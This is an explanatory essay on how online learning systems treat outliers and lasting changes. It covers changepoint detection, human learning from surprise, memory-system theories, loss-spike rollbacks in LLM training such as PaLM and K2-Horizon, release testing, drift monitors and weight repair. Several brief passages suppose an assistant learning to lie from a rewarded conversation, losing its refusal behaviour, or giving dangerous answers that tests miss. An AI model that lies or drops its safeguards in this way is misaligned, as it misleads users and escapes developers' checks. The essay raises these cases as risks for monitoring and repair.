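In statistics, a change point is the moment when a data stream's behaviour changes. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a method that tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The method stores a probability for every possible run length.

When a new observation arrives, the method multiplies the probability of each run length by how well the data from that run predicted the observation. It then moves a fixed share of each result, called the hazard rate, to a run length of zero, in case a change has just occurred. The rest goes to a run that is one observation longer. After rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, the method predicts the next observation by averaging over all the run lengths, so old data lose their weight once a change becomes likely.

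Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 measurements from a probe in a drilled well, with a hazard rate of 1 in 250. The run length dropped to zero at the abrupt jumps in the readings, which reflect changes in the rock. But Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) point out in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* that most analyses of this dataset, including Adams and MacKay's, used a version with the outliers removed. The raw data also contain very low values from short periods when the probe malfunctioned, and most existing methods can't tell these from changes in the rock.

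The basic method fails on outliers because it has only two explanations for a reading, ordinary noise and a lasting change. This is like setting the rate of freak events to zero in the delivery calculation. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) describes the same flaw and corrects it by giving some observations less weight. An earlier correction, in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018), took too much computation for fast data streams.

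To tell a freak event from a real change, Fearnhead and Rigaill divide the stream into segments, each with its own level, and choose the division with the lowest total penalty. Each reading adds its squared distance from its segment's level, up to a cap, and each new segment adds a fixed amount.

Suppose the delivery app caps the loss from each order at 100 and adds a penalty of 350 for each new segment. Treating three 60-minute orders as outliers gives a total loss of 300, which is less than the penalty. A fourth raises the total to 400, so the app starts a new segment at 60 minutes. With Tukey's loss, the same app stayed at 30 minutes permanently because late orders had no effect on its estimate. Here they still count as evidence because the app compares their total loss as outliers with the penalty for a new segment.

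Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that without the cap, a single sufficiently extreme reading always gets its own segment, even under the Huber loss. But the cap and penalty also determine how long a change must last to be detected. With these numbers, the app would miss a real change that lasted only three orders, and it would mistake four similar delays in a snowstorm for a lasting change.

### How people respond to surprises

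How much people learn from a surprise depends on the kind of surprise they expect. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) had volunteers play a game in which they placed a shield on a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon at its centre. In some blocks, the cannon kept the same aim for a while and then switched to a new one. In others, its aim drifted slowly and an occasional stray shot could land anywhere.

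Players learned more from a surprising shot when it meant the aim had changed, and less when it was a stray. When both conditions were combined, surprise had no consistent effect on learning. The P300, an electrical brain response that follows a surprising event by about a third of a second or more, grew after both kinds of surprise. A larger P300 predicted more learning when the aim could switch and less when there were stray shots, so the same surprise signal can lead to opposite adjustments. Systems such as Titans only adjust towards learning more, because they write more to memory whenever an input is surprising.

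The players had an easier problem than most online systems do. Each block contained only one kind of rare event, either stray shots or changes in aim, so they didn't have to tell the two apart.

*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives a formula for a world where the only rare events are real changes:

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Here Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred, and τ measures how uncertain the current estimate is. Suppose τ is 0.1, readings normally vary around the estimate with a standard deviation of 10, and a change occurs once in 100 readings and can move the next one anywhere between 0 and 300. A reading 20 away from the estimate gives a learning rate of 0.11. A reading 50 away gives 0.996, so the new reading almost completely replaces the old estimate. If some readings are strays, this formula could let a single one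 replace a good estimate. Nassar and colleagues' model for that case instead lowers the learning rate after a likely stray.

### Storing an event before learning from it

A system can also record an odd event immediately and let it change the main weights only slowly. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain works this way. The hippocampal system stores a new memory quickly. Each time the memory is reactivated, connections in the neocortex change a little, and these changes build up into lasting knowledge. The theory explains why damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but spares old ones.

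A delivery app built on this principle could keep a log of its last 1,000 orders and slowly train its estimate on random draws from the log. With the snowstorm order in the log, the estimate would settle near 30.6 minutes instead of jumping to 90. The app could still look up the snowstorm order right away, for example to warn other customers on the same street.

But the delay also slows the response to real changes. A hundred 60-minute orders after a move would raise the log's average to only 33 minutes. The design also doesn't determine which episodes belong in the main weights, so someone still has to decide whether to remove the snowstorm from the log.

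Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, challenge the need for two systems. They trained small networks to link ten random inputs to one set of targets and then to another. Each target combined a general rule with an arbitrary part the network had to memorize. Networks with 10 or 100 times the capacity needed to memorize the data learned and remembered both the rule and the individual pairs better than networks with just enough capacity or less.

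This weakens the argument that forgetting in the small networks of the 1980s shows a need for a second system. It is less informative about outliers, because the networks trained on their ten examples until their performance stopped improving. A heavily trained language model may also have little spare capacity, as Marek and colleagues found. Unlike extra capacity, a separate store also lets an engineer inspect an episode and delete it before it reaches the main weights.

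### Giving an odd event its own context

The psychologist Samuel Gershman and his colleagues developed latent-cause models, in which a learner assigns each observation to an unseen cause, such as "ordinary evening" or "snowstorm". It can use an existing cause or create a new one. A common version favours causes that already explain many observations. After 999 ordinary orders, it might give a new cause a prior probability of 1 in 1,000.

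When an order takes 35 minutes, it fits the ordinary cause, and the app slightly adjusts its 30-minute estimate. A 630-minute order fits so badly that the app creates a new cause and leaves the 30-minute estimate unchanged. If the delays continue, the new cause will predict them better than the ordinary one. If they stop, the app can keep the new cause for the next snowstorm.

Gershman and his colleagues used these models to explain why a lost fear can return. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone gradually stops reacting when the tone comes without shocks, but the fear often comes back later. The rat may have assigned the harmless tones to a new cause and left the old memory intact. In their experiments, reducing the shocks gradually made the fear less likely to return, presumably because the rat attributed each small change to the old cause and updated the old memory.

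An extreme event may be easier to isolate than a long series of small influences. But isolating an event does not fully protect learned dispositions. If an assistant treated a conversation that rewarded lying as having a separate cause from its other experiences, it might stay honest elsewhere but still lie whenever it recognized a similar situation.

*Controlled Forgetting* (Allred and Roy, 2019) adds a related mechanism to a network that groups images of handwritten digits. When hardly any neurons respond to an image, a special neuron treats it as new and briefly raises the other neurons' learning rates. The first neuron to respond then learns the image, while the rest stay largely unchanged. The special neuron favours neurons that rarely fire, so new learning overwrites the least-used memories. The network reached 95.36% accuracy after seeing the digits one class at a time.

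In an assistant that seldom receives harmful requests, a rule like this might overwrite the parameters behind refusal.

### Quarantine and PaLM's restarts

Developers of large language models use simpler ways to delay learning from suspicious data. According to *Every FLOP Counts*, when the training error spikes, the Ling team's software skips the update and scatters that batch's data at random among later batches, so the model can still learn from it. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for that step. The team reports that this method improved benchmark results.

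A filter based on prediction error would miss a fluent conversation that teaches dishonesty if the model predicts it well. Returning quarantined data to training also lets a harmful example eventually train the model, unless someone examines it first.

A more drastic response is to undo the updates around a spike. The best-known case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022. Its training error spiked about 20 times, according to *COPUS*. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the PaLM team restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike. The team also skipped 200 to 500 batches to leave out the data from just before and during the spike. The spikes did not recur.

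The PaLM team later trained the model on the skipped data from a different starting state and again saw no spikes, so the data alone can't have caused them. A batch's effect also depends on the current weights, which determine its gradient, and on the optimizer's running averages.

Adam's formula shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a parameter receives a gradient of 1 when its average gradient is zero. If its average squared gradient, v, is 1, the parameter moves by a tenth of the learning rate. If v has fallen to 0.0001 after a long run of tiny gradients, the same gradient moves it by three times the learning rate, or 30 times as far. PaLM used a modified version of Adafactor, a related optimizer, so its exact figures would differ.

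Molybog and colleagues attribute the spikes to a state in which Adam takes large steps almost unrelated to the direction that would reduce the error. Their 546-billion-parameter model also had spikes, but it recovered from most of them within about a dozen updates, without skipping any data. They didn't test another optimizer in a similar setup, so they haven't shown that the spikes require Adam.

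### How far back to go

A checkpoint from just before a spike may already contain the weakness that causes it. *K2-Horizon* describes a spike near step 199,555 of its largest model's training, after which the run restarted from step 199,500. Six restarts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next few steps. Restarting from step 196,000 got the model past that point. A little later, training restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before going back to step 200,000 got it past another series of spikes.

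Engineers ordered these deeper rollbacks, while monitoring software handled routine restarts from recent checkpoints. The software restarted training only if the training error stayed above 0.97 for ten updates in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. This rule avoids undoing work because of one noisy update, but it also leaves a single damaging update in place if the error soon returns to normal.

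Some failures develop too slowly for a short rollback to help. Chen and colleagues describe "time-bomb" spikes, which appear only after long training and leave the model unable to recover. Two of their 404-million-parameter models had nearly identical errors for most of training, until one began to deteriorate permanently. In such runs, rounding errors in the final layer grow rapidly before the failure. Restoring weights from a few hundred updates earlier would probably bring back much of the problem too.

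Rollback also discards useful learning. The deepest rollback of the largest K2-Horizon model erased 4,217 updates, or about 141 billion tokens of training. A team training on a fixed dataset can repeat those updates, but an online assistant would lose every correction its users had made since the checkpoint unless its developer had kept the conversations.

### Tests before accepting an update

Damage doesn't always show up in the training error, as was the case after some of the spikes that Bai and colleagues produced. At one checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, scores on a knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by about 28 and 15 points, with no spike in the error. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. The error can also spike without meaningful damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model trained on text and biological data, compared checkpoints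 from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful loss of accuracy on held-out data.

Developers can test an updated model's behaviour before releasing it, as Cursor does, but a test can easily miss rare failures. If a new version gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations on average, a test of 500 conversations has a 61% chance of missing the problem.

Small declines can also add up over many releases. Suppose a developer releases a new version every five hours and compares each one only with the one before. A loss of 0.2 points per release would look like noise, but after ten days the model would be about 10 points worse. Comparing each version with a fixed reference model would reveal the decline.

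Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested whether a frozen copy of a forecasting system, kept as a fixed reference, helps detect a lasting change in the data. The systems they tested continually adjusted their forecasts of electricity use, traffic or weather. Within 960 steps of the change, a detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen copy's errors, but in none when it used the adapting system's errors. The adapting system had adjusted to the change within 96 steps, so its errors no longer revealed it.

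Monitoring can also produce false alarms. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 readings, and one surprise could count as evidence many times. In a simulation with no real change, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. The monitor's guarantee, like the calculation with two slow orders, held only if evidence wasn't repeated in this way.

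A mistaken alarm can do more damage than the original event. In one stream of weather data, a monitor misclassified a three-step disturbance as a lasting change and made the system adapt faster. Two of the three forecasting models then produced wildly wrong forecasts. Han, Li and colleagues tried gentler responses, but the ones that resisted bad data more strongly adapted less well to real changes.

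### Repairing the weights afterwards

If a bad update gets past these safeguards, subtracting it later may not work. The snowstorm raised the delivery app's estimate by 60 minutes, but after ten ordinary orders only 21 of those minutes remain, so subtracting all 60 would leave an estimate of −9 minutes.

An exact repair restores the weights and the optimizer's averages from before the storm, then retrains on every later order except the bad one. This requires a complete log and a lot of computation. The log may also contain effects of the damage, such as replies from users whom an assistant treated coldly.

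In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) propose a repair that needs only the weights from before and after training. They split the total change in each weight matrix into separate directions. They keep the large ones, which they expect to hold what the model was meant to learn, and undo the rest, which they treat as noise. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median size.

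The experiments used two models, of about 3 and 4 billion parameters, each trained separately on seven tasks. The table compares the method with two other repairs. "Other gains" are improvements on tests unrelated to the training task.

| Repair | Damage repaired | Other gains kept | Performance on the new task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the large directions | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Blend the old and new weights | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
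| Undo individual weight changes that seem likely to cause forgetting | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

The method also restored safe behaviour that training on harmless data had weakened, but it may work poorly after an extreme example. With plain gradient descent, a short example changes each weight matrix in only a few directions, and an extreme one could make those changes very large. The method might then keep the damage from the extreme example and discard smaller changes that the model had learned from ordinary data.
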